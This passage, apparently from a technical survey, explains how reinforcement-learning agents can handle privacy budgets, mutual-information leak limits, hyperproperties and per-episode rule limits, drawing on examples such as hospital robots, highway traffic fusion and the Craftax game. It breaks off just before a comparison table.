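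Later work changes how the agent uses its remaining budget. A follow-up from the same group, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), varies the budget during training so that the agent explores more safely. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) identifies which states are safe for each remaining budget, since a state that is safe with 7 units left may be unsafe with 2. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, replace the infinite penalty with a bounded one that depends on the violation accumulated so far. They prove that over T steps both the lost reward and the total violation grow no faster than about √T. That bound suits a limit on a long-run average, but a privacy budget requires that the total never exceed a stated figure.

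*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) is a closer match for privacy. Its method removes every action that would use more of the budget than the agent has left. This works only if each action's budget use is known beforehand and at least one action uses none. The method suits privacy releases whose loss can be calculated in advance, but not collisions or unsafe temperatures, which depend on what happens after the action.

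### Spending a privacy budget over time

*Optimal Real-Time Fusion of Time-Series Data Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (Weng and Nekouei, 2026) describes an agent that plans the use of its privacy budget in this way. In the main example, some cars on a stretch of road report their position and speed through the drivers' phones. A *fusion centre*, a program that combines the reports, publishes one noisy output at each time step. A traffic authority uses these outputs to estimate traffic density in vehicles per kilometre. Someone else might use them to infer a driver's movements.

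The fusion centre must minimise the authority's total estimation error over K steps while keeping the total privacy loss within a budget B for every possible sequence of outputs. The privacy loss is the Rényi loss, which compares two sets of records that differ in everything one car has reported, so the budget protects the car's whole trip along the road rather than a single reading.

The fusion centre keeps two quantities from step to step. One is the remaining budget s, which starts at B and falls by the loss L of each release:

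$$s_{k+1}=s_k-L_k,\qquad s_1=B$$

The other is a *belief state*. It consists of the probabilities that an observer who knows how traffic behaves and has seen every output so far would assign to the current density and to everything the cars have reported. Bayes' rule updates the belief state after each release. It shows how uncertain the authority still is, and so how much another accurate output would help. It also shows what an adversary could have inferred about the drivers.

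Both quantities depend only on the outputs already published. An outsider who knew the fusion centre's policy could calculate them, so the amount of privacy budget it uses on the next release reveals nothing new. This avoids the problem in the nurse example, where blocking the third answer revealed what it was.

With these two quantities, Weng and Nekouei write down the best policy as a recursion. Let J_k be the smallest total error still to come from step k onwards, and let e be the error of the authority's estimate X̃ of the true density X:

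$$J_k(s_k,b_k)=\min_{C_k}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e(X_k,\tilde X_k)+J_{k+1}(s_{k+1},b_{k+1})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_k(C_k)\le s_k$$

Here C_k is the fusion centre's rule for step k, which gives the probability of every output for every possible set of reports. The minimisation has to choose the whole rule at once because the privacy loss depends on how these probabilities differ between sets of reports. At the last step there is no reason to save any budget. At each earlier step, the equation balances a smaller error now against the larger errors that having less budget will cause later.

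Solving this exactly is impractical because the belief state covers every possible history of every car. Weng and Nekouei therefore restrict the fusion centre to a simpler kind of rule.

### A rule that cannot overspend

Under the simpler rule, a neural network turns each car's reports into d numbers between 0 and 1. (Here d is not the limit of a constrained Markov decision process.) The fusion centre multiplies each car's numbers by a strength g, sums the results across cars, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Because the noise level is fixed, a larger g makes the reports stand out more clearly.

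Changing one car's reports can move each of its numbers by at most 1. If ḡ is the largest strength that the fusion centre gives any car, the change moves each part of the output by at most ḡ. For Gaussian noise, the Rényi loss depends only on the size of this shift compared with the noise:

$$L_k=\frac{\alpha d}{2}\,\bar g_k^{\,2}$$

With α = 2 and d = 1, a release of strength g uses g² of the privacy budget. An agent with a budget of s left can therefore use a strength of at most √s, or √(2s/(αd)) in general. Before each release, the program reduces any larger strength to this maximum. With this *clipping*, the agent cannot exceed its budget, however badly trained the network is. When the budget reaches zero, the maximum strength is also zero, and the fusion centre publishes pure noise.

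Suppose the fusion centre has a budget of 1.5 for three releases. It could spend 0.5 on each, at a strength of √0.5, or about 0.71. Or it could spend 1.0 on the first release and 0.25 on each of the others, at strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. In the second plan, the remaining budget is 0.5 after the first release and 0.25 after the second. If the network then output a strength of 0.9 for the third, the program would cut it to 0.5.

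Which plan is better depends on what the authority wants to know. In the simplest case, it wants to recover one car's number. Dividing the output by g gives an estimate with error variance 1/g². If the number is different at every step, the authority can use only that step's release to estimate it, but if the number never changes, the authority can combine all the releases so far, and the variance is 1 divided by the total budget spent.

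| Spending | Strengths | Error variance if the number is new each time | Error variance if the number never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 | 2, 2, 2 (total 6) | 2, 1, 0.67 (total 3.67) |
| 1.0, 0.25, 0.25 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 4, 4 (total 9) | 1, 0.8, 0.67 (total 2.47) |

When the number is new each time, equal spending gives the smaller total error. The uneven plan would be better only if an error at the first step mattered more than four times as much as an error at either of the others. When the number never changes, spending early is better because the authority can keep using the first output. So a planner needs to know both how much budget is left and how informative past outputs still are about the current number.

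The budget of 1.5 is measured in Rényi differential privacy at α = 2. For this kind of noise, it converts to an ordinary ε of about 7 at δ = 10⁻⁶, which is a fairly loose guarantee.

### Training and the highway test

Weng and Nekouei train the fusion centre to choose its strengths with *proximal policy optimisation*, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. At each update, the algorithm divides the new policy's probability of taking an action by the old policy's, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio too far from 1. The action is the set of strengths, and the reward is the negative of the estimation error. The policy observes the remaining budget and a summary of past outputs. A neural network with a memory produces this summary, which replaces the full belief state.

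Training alternates between two stages. One stage uses gradient descent to improve the network that processes the cars' reports and the network that estimates the density, while the strengths policy stays fixed. The other uses proximal policy optimisation to improve the strengths policy while the two networks stay fixed. The budget covers only the drivers on the road when the finished system is running, not those whose recorded trips were used to train it.

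Weng and Nekouei ran their test on 45 minutes of recorded southbound traffic from a 400-metre segment of US Highway 101. Each episode had 100 steps of 0.2 seconds. They used 80% of the data for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The baseline was a fusion centre of the same form with constant strengths, which divides the budget equally among the steps. A total budget of 1.5 therefore gives 0.015 per step. If α = 2 and d = 1, the strength is about 0.12, so one car can shift an output by at most an eighth of the noise's standard deviation.

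At this budget, the adaptive policy spent more privacy budget than the baseline between 2 and 8 seconds into the episode, and its estimates followed the true density more closely. Weng and Nekouei also varied the total budget and report that the adaptive policy had lower errors than the baseline with the same total. They show the errors only in charts, so readers can only estimate the size of the gain.

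Equal spending is a weak baseline for judging whether adapting helps, because the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reacting to past outputs from the benefit of spending unevenly. A schedule fixed in advance, with more spending between 2 and 8 seconds, might have achieved much of the same gain without any gauge or belief state.

### Schedules fixed in advance

Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to Spend Privacy*, study how good a fixed schedule can be. They consider training a model on private records with Gaussian noise added at every step. If the noise at a step has variance u, measured relative to the largest effect one record can have, the step adds 1/(2u) to the total privacy loss. Before training begins, they choose the noise for every step so that the final model should be as close as possible to the one that training without noise would have produced.

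They prove that the best schedule always uses the whole budget. Noise at the last step goes straight into the final model, so a designer with budget left over could always improve the result by reducing that noise. When the training steps are linear, they also derive a square-root rule, under which a step whose noise does four times as much damage should receive twice the budget. The same rule applies to the three releases above when the number is new each time. Spending 1.0, 0.25 and 0.25 is then the best plan if an error at the first step matters sixteen times as much as an error at either of the others.

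A fixed schedule also keeps the accounting simple. Working it out from public or synthetic data uses none of the privacy budget. If designers consult the private records, the selection procedure must itself be private, and Biccari and Song add its privacy loss to the total. In their experiments, the optimised schedule gave better predictions than spending the budget equally when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) periodically jumped back up. But the simpler rule of spending in proportion to the learning rate did about as well.

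A fixed schedule suits a training run because the designer knows the sequence of steps and can simulate it beforehand. If no one can predict whether a hospital ward will be busiest at minute 3 or minute 17, the designer of a fixed schedule has to guess, whereas a robot that can see its remaining budget can hold some back and respond. Sootla and colleagues found the same difference between their two pendulums.

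### Choosing ε from a risk score

An agent can also adjust its privacy loss at each release without tracking the total. In *ALPINE*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider phones and sensors that add noise to their readings before sending them to a nearby server. The device calculates a risk score between 0 and 1 from the state of the wireless link, the sensitivity of the data, the other sensitive information that accompanies them, and the load on its processor and memory. *ALPINE* suggests sensitivity values such as 1.0 for location, 0.8 for health and 0.3 for environmental readings. A reinforcement learning agent then picks an ε for the release. Its reward rises with privacy, especially when the risk is high, and falls with accuracy loss and energy use.

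The agent's state consists only of the risk score, and its reward doesn't depend on how much ε the device has already used. Cheng and colleagues cite the rule that privacy losses add up, but they use it to divide a budget among sensors and set no cap on the sum over time. Their "privacy budget" is the ε of a single release. In their trial deployment, a device sent a temperature reading every two seconds, or 1,800 an hour. Even at ε = 0.1 per reading, the total after an hour would be 180 under basic composition, and the agent would have no incentive to slow down.

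Cheng and colleagues offer evidence that the noise protects people in practice. On one dataset, an attack to detect whether a record was in the data did little better than chance at every ε they tested. On another, the noise made it much harder, when ε was small, for attackers to recover a household's electricity use by smoothing successive noisy readings. These results cover particular attacks, whereas a cap on total ε would limit any attack. Cheng and colleagues name control through a constrained Markov decision process as future work. A simpler fix would be to subtract each ε from a running total, show the agent what is left, and refuse any release whose ε exceeds it.

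### Where the battery comparison stops

A privacy budget is like a battery in the ways that matter most for planning, since each use lowers it by a definite amount and the amount left affects what the agent should do next. The fusion centre's budget is in one way easier to stay within than an energy allowance, because the centre can calculate how much budget a release will use before making it, and can always publish pure noise, which uses none. A robot climbing stairs can measure the energy used only after the climb, when it may have too little left to get back.

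But a robot can recharge its battery, whereas nobody can take back what a visitor has already learned. If the robot gets a new privacy budget every morning, whatever it reveals that day adds to what it revealed on earlier days.

The privacy budget also has no sensor to measure it. If an energy gauge is wrong, someone notices when the battery runs flat. But if a programmer forgets to deduct one kind of release from the privacy budget, such as a status light that changes with patients' conditions, the record shows more budget than actually remains. The robot continues to work normally, and the patients may never find out.

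The program that tracks the remaining budget also needs more information than a battery gauge does. In Sauté RL, the environment reports how much of the budget each step uses, so the wrapper needs no information about how the agent chose its action. In the traffic example, an output of 0.8 uses 1.0 of the budget if the fusion centre used a strength of 1, and 0.25 if it used a strength of 0.5. The program can't tell which from the output alone, so it has to calculate the loss from the policy. Weng and Nekouei can do this with a short formula because they restricted the policy to a weighted sum with Gaussian noise. For an unrestricted policy, the program would have to compare the outputs for every pair of possible histories that differ in one car. A robot that uses a large neural network to pick its route has no such formula. Its designer would first have to make one possible, for example by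 adding noise of a known size to the choice of route.

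## Why a privacy leak cannot be read off a single action

When a robot's motor overheats, the designer can find the second it happened and penalize the robot for it. The designer can't penalize privacy leaks action by action in this way, because whether an action reveals something depends on what the robot would have done for someone else. Turning left into a corridor, for example, reveals a diagnosis only if the robot would have been less likely to turn left for a patient without that diagnosis, and an observer can't tell whether that is true from the left turn alone.

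### Two corridors and a hidden coin

Suppose a visitor wants to know whether a patient has diabetes, as half of the patients on the ward do. The visitor knows the robot's policy and sees whether it leaves the patient's room by corridor A or corridor B.

The argument that no ordinary cost can measure the leak has two premises. The first is that the expected total of an ordinary cost is linear in the occupancy measure. If the robot tosses a coin before each round and follows policy 1 on heads and policy 2 on tails, its occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' occupancy measures, so by linearity its expected cost is the average of their expected costs. The second premise is that leaks do not average in this way.

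Policy 1 takes corridor A for patients with diabetes and B for the others, and policy 2 does the reverse. Under either policy, the visitor learns for certain whether the patient has diabetes, which is one *bit*, the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. If the robot instead chooses between the policies with a fair coin toss the visitor can't see, it leaves by A half the time whether or not the patient has diabetes, so the visitor learns nothing. If scores for individual actions added up to the leak, they would have to total 1 for each policy and therefore 1 for the mixture. The mixture leaks 0, so no such scores exist.

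A limit on a single cost fails for the same reason, because if both policies exceed it, so does their average. But a constrained Markov decision process with two costs can express this particular rule. The first cost is 2 when the robot takes A for a patient with diabetes and −2 when it takes A for anyone else, so its expected total is the difference between the two groups in how often the robot uses A. The second cost is the negative of the first. If the designer requires both expected totals to be at most 0, the robot must use A equally often in both groups, and the leak is zero.

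That workaround fails when the robot can influence the secret. Suppose the robot chooses which of two laboratories receives a sample, and a visitor wants to know which one has it. One policy always delivers to the first laboratory and returns by corridor A. Another always delivers to the second and returns by corridor B. Under either policy, a visitor who knows the policy already knows where the sample is and learns nothing more from the robot's choice of corridor. If the robot picks between the two policies with a hidden, fair coin flip, the visitor learns a full bit from seeing the corridor. The mixture meets every ordinary limit that both policies meet, so no set of such limits can allow the two policies and forbid the mixture.

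### Leaks that need two actions

Two actions can together leak information that neither leaks alone. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between two corridors to the patient's room. On the way back, it takes the same corridor if the patient has diabetes and the other one if not. A visitor who sees both trips learns the diagnosis, but one who sees only a single trip learns nothing, because each corridor is equally likely whether or not the patient has diabetes.

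This leak is even less like an ordinary cost. Suppose the robot's state consists of the diagnosis and whether it is going or returning, and the policy is allowed to remember the first corridor. A policy that tosses a fresh coin for each trip leaks nothing, while the policy above leaks a bit. Yet the two policies visit each pair of state and action equally often, so they have the same occupancy measure, and any function of that measure, linear or not, gives them the same value. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares 17 ways of stating what an agent should achieve, accordingly lists objectives that depend on the occupancy measure separately from objectives that depend on the probabilities of whole runs.

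### A limit on mutual information

Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, trained agents under a direct limit on the leak. They divide the state into a sensitive part u, such as a diagnosis, and a non-sensitive part x. The leak is the *mutual information* between the action and the sensitive part, meaning the average amount that seeing one tells an observer about the other:

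$$I(a_t;u_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(u_t\mid a_t)-\log q(u_t)\big]$$

Here q(u_t) is the probability the observer assigns to the true secret before seeing the action, and q(u_t | a_t) is the probability afterwards. With natural logarithms, the leak is measured in *nats* (one bit is about 0.69 nats). The agent must maximize reward while keeping the leak at each step t below a limit. The definition assumes an observer who knows the policy and how the environment behaves, and who has unlimited computing power, so a real observer who sees the same action can learn no more on average.

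Cundy and Ermon distinguish four kinds of observer. Each leak in the table is at least as large as the one above it, because mutual information cannot fall when an observer sees more or tries to infer more. Here τ denotes the whole sequence over an episode.

| What the observer sees | What the observer wants to know | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| One action | The secret at that step | I(a_t; u_t) |
| All actions | The secret at one step | I(τ_a; u_t) |
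| All actions | The secrets at every step | I(τ_a; τ_u) |
| All actions and non-sensitive states | The secrets at every step | I(τ_a, τ_x; τ_u) |

Their main method protects against the observer in the top row, such as a hospital visitor who passes the robot once. A patient in the next bed sees many actions and could exploit the two-trip leak, which the top row does not cover.

Mutual information is an average, so limiting it protects rare secrets poorly. If one patient in a thousand has a certain disease, and the robot's behaviour reveals with certainty whether a patient has it, the leak is only 0.008 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats would allow this, but differential privacy would not, because it limits the worst case rather than the average.

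The leak also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. In the laboratory example, a robot that always used the first laboratory had a leak of zero, although the visitor knew exactly where the sample was. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (Shi, Udupa and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the uncertainty the observer has left after watching. That uncertainty is also zero in this example, but on this measure zero is the worst possible score. The two measures rank policies identically if the agent can't affect the secret, but if it can, a designer who wants the sample's location to stay secret should use the remaining uncertainty.

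Shi and colleagues give an example in which an agent needs memory to hide well. The agent can wait at its starting point or leave. If it leaves, it moves at random to one of two places and stays there. Each place has a sensor with a 50% chance of detecting the agent at each step it is there. The agent wants an observer to be unsure, after two steps, whether it is at the first place. If it waits one step and then leaves, the sensors have only one chance to detect it, and the observer is left with 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. A policy without memory must use the same probability of leaving at both steps, and the best such policy leaves about 0.41 bits. However, the agent only needs to remember which step it is on, and knowing this can also help an agent with an ordinary cost when the episode is short.

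### Why hiding the diagnosis from the robot fails

Cundy and Ermon point out that the simpler approach of leaving the sensitive variable out of the robot's observations fails whenever the robot observes something correlated with that variable, as a postcode can be with race.

Suppose the robot can't see patients' diagnoses but has a list of those who have asked for an evening visit. 80% of patients with diabetes ask, compared with 20% of the others. If the robot visits everyone who asks, a visitor who sees it arrive can raise their estimate that the patient has diabetes from 50% to 80%. Because the robot can't see the diagnoses, it has to ignore the requests to avoid leaking anything, and then it does what patients want only half the time.

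A robot that sees the diagnosis can do better, because it can offset the correlation between having diabetes and asking for a visit. Among patients with diabetes, it visits five in eight of those who ask and none of the rest. Among the others, it visits everyone who asks and three in eight of those who don't. Half of each group gets a visit, so visits reveal nothing about the diagnosis, and the robot does what patients want 70% of the time.

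### Training against an adversary

Cundy and Ermon enforce their limit with the Lagrangian method, which penalizes each nat of leakage at step t by λ_t. The leak is hard to calculate because the policy gives the probability of an action for each state, while the formula requires the probability of a secret given the action.

They estimate it with an *adversary*, a second neural network that learns to guess the secret from the action. In each round of training, the agent runs a batch of episodes, the adversary improves its guesses, and the agent then changes its policy to earn more reward and make the guesses worse. The quantity inside the brackets of the formula works like a penalty for that round. Under policy 1, taking corridor A for a patient with diabetes carries a penalty of 0.69 nats. Once the robot uses A equally often for everyone, the same action in the same state carries no penalty.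 The penalties are correct for a small change of policy, after which the adversary has to learn new ones.

An action can also change what later actions reveal, by changing the situations in which the agent takes them. To account for this, the method gives each earlier action a weight:

$$w=\frac{p(s_{t'+1}\mid s_{t'},a_{t'})}{q(s_{t'+1}\mid s_{t'})}$$

The numerator is the probability of the next state after that action, and the denominator is the probability of the same state averaged over the actions the policy might have taken. A weight of 2 means the action made the next state twice as likely as average, so it gets a correspondingly larger share of the responsibility for later leaks. Calculating these weights requires a model of how the environment responds to actions.

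No such model is needed for the strongest observer, in the bottom row of the table. The leak to this observer is never smaller than the leak to any other, so limiting it limits them all, but the limit can be far stricter than necessary. Cundy and Ermon describe a bank whose customers' starting incomes depend on whether they belong to a minority. An observer who sees every income can infer a good deal about minority status from the starting incomes alone, so the leak stays high even if the bank's decisions add nothing to it.

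### Buying privacy in advance

In the clearest experiment, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites. The owner has one of four internet addresses, and the secret is which one. At each of 10 steps, the assistant can connect through one of four *mirrors*, which are copies of the site. The mirror that matches the owner's address earns 1 point, and the others earn 0.5. The assistant can also use a step to buy a VPN, a service that makes every mirror worth 0.9 from then on.

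| Policy | Average leak per step (nats) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy constraint | 1.38 | 10 |
| Mutual-information constraint | 0.0047 | 8.10 |
| Differentially private learner, highest noise | 0.11 | 7.5 |
| Same mirror every time, no VPN | 0 | 6.25 |

The unconstrained assistant always uses the matching mirror, which reveals the address completely. This leaks ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the maximum for four equally likely addresses. The constrained assistant buys the VPN at the first step and then uses the same mirror nine times, whatever the address. The last row, which was calculated rather than found by experiment, shows that the assistant could have hidden the address without planning ahead, but would have earned much less.

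The differentially private learner adds noise to protect the reward function it learned from rather than the owner's address, so Cundy and Ermon expected it to do worse here. They conclude that the existing form of differential privacy isn't well suited to hiding part of the state.

This task has so few possibilities that Cundy and Ermon could measure the leak by counting how often each address and action occurred together. In another task, they had to rely on a learned adversary. The agent in that task pushes a drifting particle in one of four directions to keep it near a central point, and one of the particle's two coordinates is secret. The adversary was built on the assumption that the secret coordinate follows a bell curve for each action. Under that assumption, the trained agent's measured leak fell to zero. An estimator that doesn't assume a bell curve showed the leak rising again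 late in the episode, as the coordinate's distribution changed shape.

The agent had learned to defeat that particular adversary. A weak adversary makes a policy look more private than it is, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the adversary misses. Cundy and Ermon suggest a more flexible adversary. A hospital could also test the finished policy against adversaries that played no part in training.

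The choice of which steps to protect also matters. In a delivery task where the secret stays the same for the whole episode, Cundy and Ermon heavily penalized leaks at the first step only. The agent treated both groups of customers alike at that step, even though this moved it away from one group, and then revealed a lot about the secret at the next step.

They also tried the method on a simulated food-assistance programme, using census records of 5,304 households in Washington, D.C., with race as the sensitive variable. For a single decision, requiring zero leakage is the same as requiring *demographic parity*, a fairness rule under which each group receives each decision equally often. The unconstrained agent followed the poverty line strictly, while the constrained agent gave assistance partly at random. Cundy and Ermon say it is unclear whether the rule makes sense as a notion of fairness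 over many steps.

### Requirements that compare runs

An inspector can read each round's log separately to check that the motor never exceeds 80 degrees. To check that visitors can't tell who has diabetes, the inspector has to compare rounds with different patients. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named requirements of this kind *hyperproperties*, which are conditions on a set of runs rather than on each run separately.

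Researchers have mostly used hyperproperties to check finished systems. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) examines the login program of a chat server called GabFeed, where an attacker can learn about a secret key from how long the program takes. For any two keys, the program should have nearly the same probability of finishing within k steps. Both the paper's tool and an earlier one found that GabFeed violates this requirement.

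*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to meet hyperproperties. In one example, a firefighting robot and a medical robot must stay within two cells of each other on a grid, and the medical robot must keep out of each fire zone until the fire there is out. The paper writes this requirement in a temporal logic as "for every path of the firefighter, there exists a path of the medic such that...". It then replaces "there exists" with a function that the agents learn, which takes the firefighter's path and returns a suitable path for the medic. The reward measures the margin by which the pair meets the requirement. If the distance must be less than 3, for example, robots at a distance of 1 score 2. The score for a whole run is its lowest score at any step.

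In a test where two agents had to reach their goals without colliding, ordinary learning took 41 steps on one map, learning with a shield took 33, and HypRL took 23. Neither the shield nor HypRL had any collisions on that map. On another map, HypRL took 12 steps and the shield took 75, but HypRL averaged 0.53 collisions while the shield had none. Rewarding agents for meeting a requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that they will meet it.

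*HyPOLE*, a 2026 follow-up by Rafieioskouei, Hsu and colleagues, covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and act separately. Its experiments use battle scenarios from the game StarCraft II and a wildfire task.

These methods would need changes before they could protect a diagnosis. In HypRL the two paths belong to two robots with separate policies. For privacy they would have to be two possible rounds of the same robot, with different patients, under one policy. A privacy requirement also has to compare probabilities, as the GabFeed requirement does, and not just individual paths. Shi and colleagues consider a system in which two paths look identical to an observer, one with the secret and one without. This system would satisfy a rule that only requires a matching path without the secret to exist. But if the path with the secret has probability 0.99 and the other has probability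 0.01, the observer can be 99% sure of the secret.

### What a single reward can express

A single reward function cannot fully express even an ordinary limit. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study when one reward function over states and actions can rank all policies in the same order as a given task. They prove that, for a task combining several rewards, this is possible only when the task ranks policies by a weighted sum of those rewards. Maximizing a reward while keeping another quantity under a limit does not fit this form, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets.

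This is consistent with the success of the Lagrangian method, which only has to find the best policy. In the staircase example, the steady penalty exactly cancels the gain from hurrying, so a policy with 14 hot seconds per round scores the same as one with 2, although only one meets the limit. The penalty gives the correct best achievable score but can rank other policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because in a complex task the learner rarely reaches the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

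Skalse and Abate prove similar results for two other kinds of task. In one, the designer is risk-averse and prefers a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. In the other, the requirement concerns what the agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one building, a designer could list the states from which the robot can get back and penalise the rest. But a new locked door would make the list wrong, and no single reward works for all buildings. Skalse and Abate note that specialised algorithms can still learn many of these tasks, so their theorems limit what rewards can express rather than what agents can learn.

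### Adding the observer's belief to the state

The standard remedy for risk is state augmentation, which here means adding the points the agent has earned so far to the state. A natural objection is that the same remedy must work for privacy, because adding the observer's belief to the state would make the leak an ordinary cost again.

Let b be the probability that the visitor assigns to diabetes, starting at 0.5. The information gained at each step is the average drop in the visitor's uncertainty, and the leak for the whole round is the sum of these drops. But the change in b after an action depends on the policy. When the robot takes corridor A, b rises to 1 under policy 1, falls to 0 under policy 2, and stays at 0.5 under the hidden mixture. An ordinary Markov decision process doesn't allow the next state to depend on the policy like this.

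The objection works if an action is redefined as a complete rule giving the probability of each corridor for each diagnosis, just as Weng and Nekouei's fusion centre chose a rule for its outputs. For a given belief, every rule leaks a definite amount, which a designer can enter as an ordinary cost. "A for diabetes, B otherwise" leaks one bit, so does its reverse, and "A half the time for everyone" leaks none. The earlier proof still holds, because the half-and-half rule now has its own entry in the list of costs and is no longer an average of the other two. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between the two revealing rules, the visitor must know the result to update b, so the leak is still one bit.

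So the objection is correct in principle, but the enlarged problem is much harder to solve. With twenty patients who each may or may not have diabetes, the belief has to cover about a million combinations, and each rule has to specify what the robot would do in each. A patient's wife, a nurse and a stranger also start with different beliefs and see different parts of the round, so protecting against each of them separately requires a separate belief for each.

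Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on an easier case, in which the observer sees both the system's measurements and its control inputs. The observer's remaining uncertainty about the system's path is then a sum over steps, which standard planning software can handle. In their own problem the observer can't see the controls, and they report that the uncertainty can no longer be written as a sum of that form.

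Another option is to change what the observer sees. *Synthesis of Dynamic Masks for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives the example of a robot that brings equipment to one of three laboratories in a drug research facility while a competitor watches through a network of sensors. A program called the masking agent tries to keep the competitor uncertain about where the robot ends up. Like a shield, this program is separate from the robot.

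### Physical requirements with the same structure

Many ethical rules concern a single action, such as the rule that parcels go only to the addressee, but some physical requirements concern the whole policy. Suppose the hospital wants its robot to wear down the floors of two corridors, A and B, equally. Always using one corridor fails and an even mixture succeeds, just as with the diagnosis. The hospital can express this requirement with two ordinary limits, as it could for the diabetes example. Another physical requirement, staying able to return to the charger, depends on what the robot could do as well as on what it does. Hsu and colleagues developed their method for hyperproperties on tasks such as avoiding collisions and staying in range.

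The hospital can track floor wear by counting the robot's trips through each corridor, but to calculate a privacy leak, it has to assume what the observer already knew and could see.

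## Limits on average, limits per episode and absolute prohibitions

Even if a hospital can count breaches exactly, it still has to decide what its limit applies to. Suppose the delivery robot should not wake patients on its night rounds, and bed sensors record every waking. Two robots each wake 0.5 patients per round on average. The steady robot wakes one patient every second round, while the erratic robot wakes five patients every tenth round and nobody in the other nine.

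With a cost of 1 per waking, the expected total cost is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the steady robot and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the erratic one. If they also deliver the same number of parcels, a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) scores them identically. Any limit d admits both robots or neither, and in the Lagrangian method any multiplier λ subtracts the same amount from both scores. Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, point out that a planner can solve such a problem exactly as a linear program whose unknowns are the occupancies of the state-action pairs. The calculation does not use the number of wakings that fall in the same round.

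Ward staff could easily tell the robots apart but might disagree about which is worse. If the rule is "at most one waking per round", the steady robot always keeps it, while the erratic robot breaks it in 10% of its rounds. If the rule is "no wakings", the erratic robot does better, because it wakes no one in 90% of its rounds, compared with 50% for the steady robot.

### Averaging before or after judging

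A designer who cares about single rounds can change the order of two operations. Let R be the total reward in an episode, v the number of violations, and u a *utility*, a formula that turns the two totals into one score. The designer can average the totals over episodes and then apply u, or apply u to each episode and then average the scores:

$$V_{\text{SER}}=u\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R],\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]\big),\qquad V_{\text{ESR}}=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[u(R,v)\big]$$

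Researchers call the first *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and the second *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, so both robots score the same whatever the weights are. SER and ESR can differ when u has a threshold. Suppose both robots earn 30 points in every round, and u is 30 if the round has at most one waking and 0 otherwise. SER applies u to the average round, which has 30 points and 0.5 wakings, so both robots score 30. ESR averages u over the rounds, so the steady robot scores 30 and the erratic robot scores 0.9 × 30 = 27.

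Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use a smooth version of this utility. For a limit of k violations per episode and a charge of ρ for each one,

$$u(R,v)=\sigma\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-\rho\,v$$

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the factor in front of R is close to 1 while the episode is within its limit and close to 0 once it goes over. With k = 1 and ρ = 1, an episode with 34 points is worth 34 with no violations, about 32.9 with one and about −1.9 with two. The form is *thresholded lexicographic*, meaning that reward counts only among episodes that meet the limit, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

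To train on this score, Singh and colleagues reward each step with the change it causes in u, so that an episode's rewards add up to its final u. If the agent has earned 20 points and committed one violation, a second violation lowers u from about 19 to −2, a loss of 21. If it had earned only 2 points, the loss would be 3. The agent therefore has to observe its running totals, much as an agent in Sauté RL observes its remaining budget.

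Adding the number of wakings so far to the state also fixes the CMDP. The hospital can then assign a cost of 1 to the second waking of a round and 0 to every other. The expected total cost is the share of rounds that go over the limit, which is 0 for the steady robot and 0.1 for the erratic one. Singh and colleagues' claim that no additive objective can express a budget per episode therefore holds only when the state leaves out the count.

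They also write that, under ESR, good episodes cannot make up for a bad one. The formula is less strict, because it still averages over episodes. Going over the limit lowers an episode's score by a large but finite amount, about 35 points. A behaviour with a 1% chance of going over therefore raises the average score if it adds more than about 0.35 points to each of the other episodes.

### The Craftax experiment

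Singh and colleagues tested the idea in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. They defined three dilemmas in which breaking a rule should earn the agent more points:

- In *No Killing*, the agent must not kill cows, bats or snails, which are easy food. It can grow plants instead.
- In *Sustainability*, every unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
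- In *Proportional Force*, the agent must not kill a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away.

The study compared four training methods. The simplest subtracts 10 points for each violation. One version of it also ends the episode at the first violation, another ends it at the fourth, and a third never ends it because of violations. The second method multiplies the penalty by a weight, varied from 0.1 to 10. The Lagrangian method keeps average violations under a limit between 0.5 and 4. The last method maximises the thresholded utility under ESR.

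With variants and controls, this came to 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues then ran every agent for about 2,400 episodes per setting in a version of the game that counts violations without penalising them or ending the episode. They wrote their own counter because the game's achievement records include only the first kill of each type of creature in an episode, which would have hidden the episodes they were looking for.

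The four methods are indistinguishable by their averages, because they all lie on the same curve of mean return against mean violations. The unconstrained agent scored about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its No Killing episodes. Bringing violations close to zero reduced the score to about 31 or 32 under every method. Singh and colleagues expected the methods to share a curve, because both averages are linear in the occupancy measure, so some weighting of reward and penalty can reach each point on it. If one method had seemed to do better than the others, they would have suspected that they had tuned the others badly.

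The differences appear in single episodes. The table compares three agents on No Killing with fairly similar returns.

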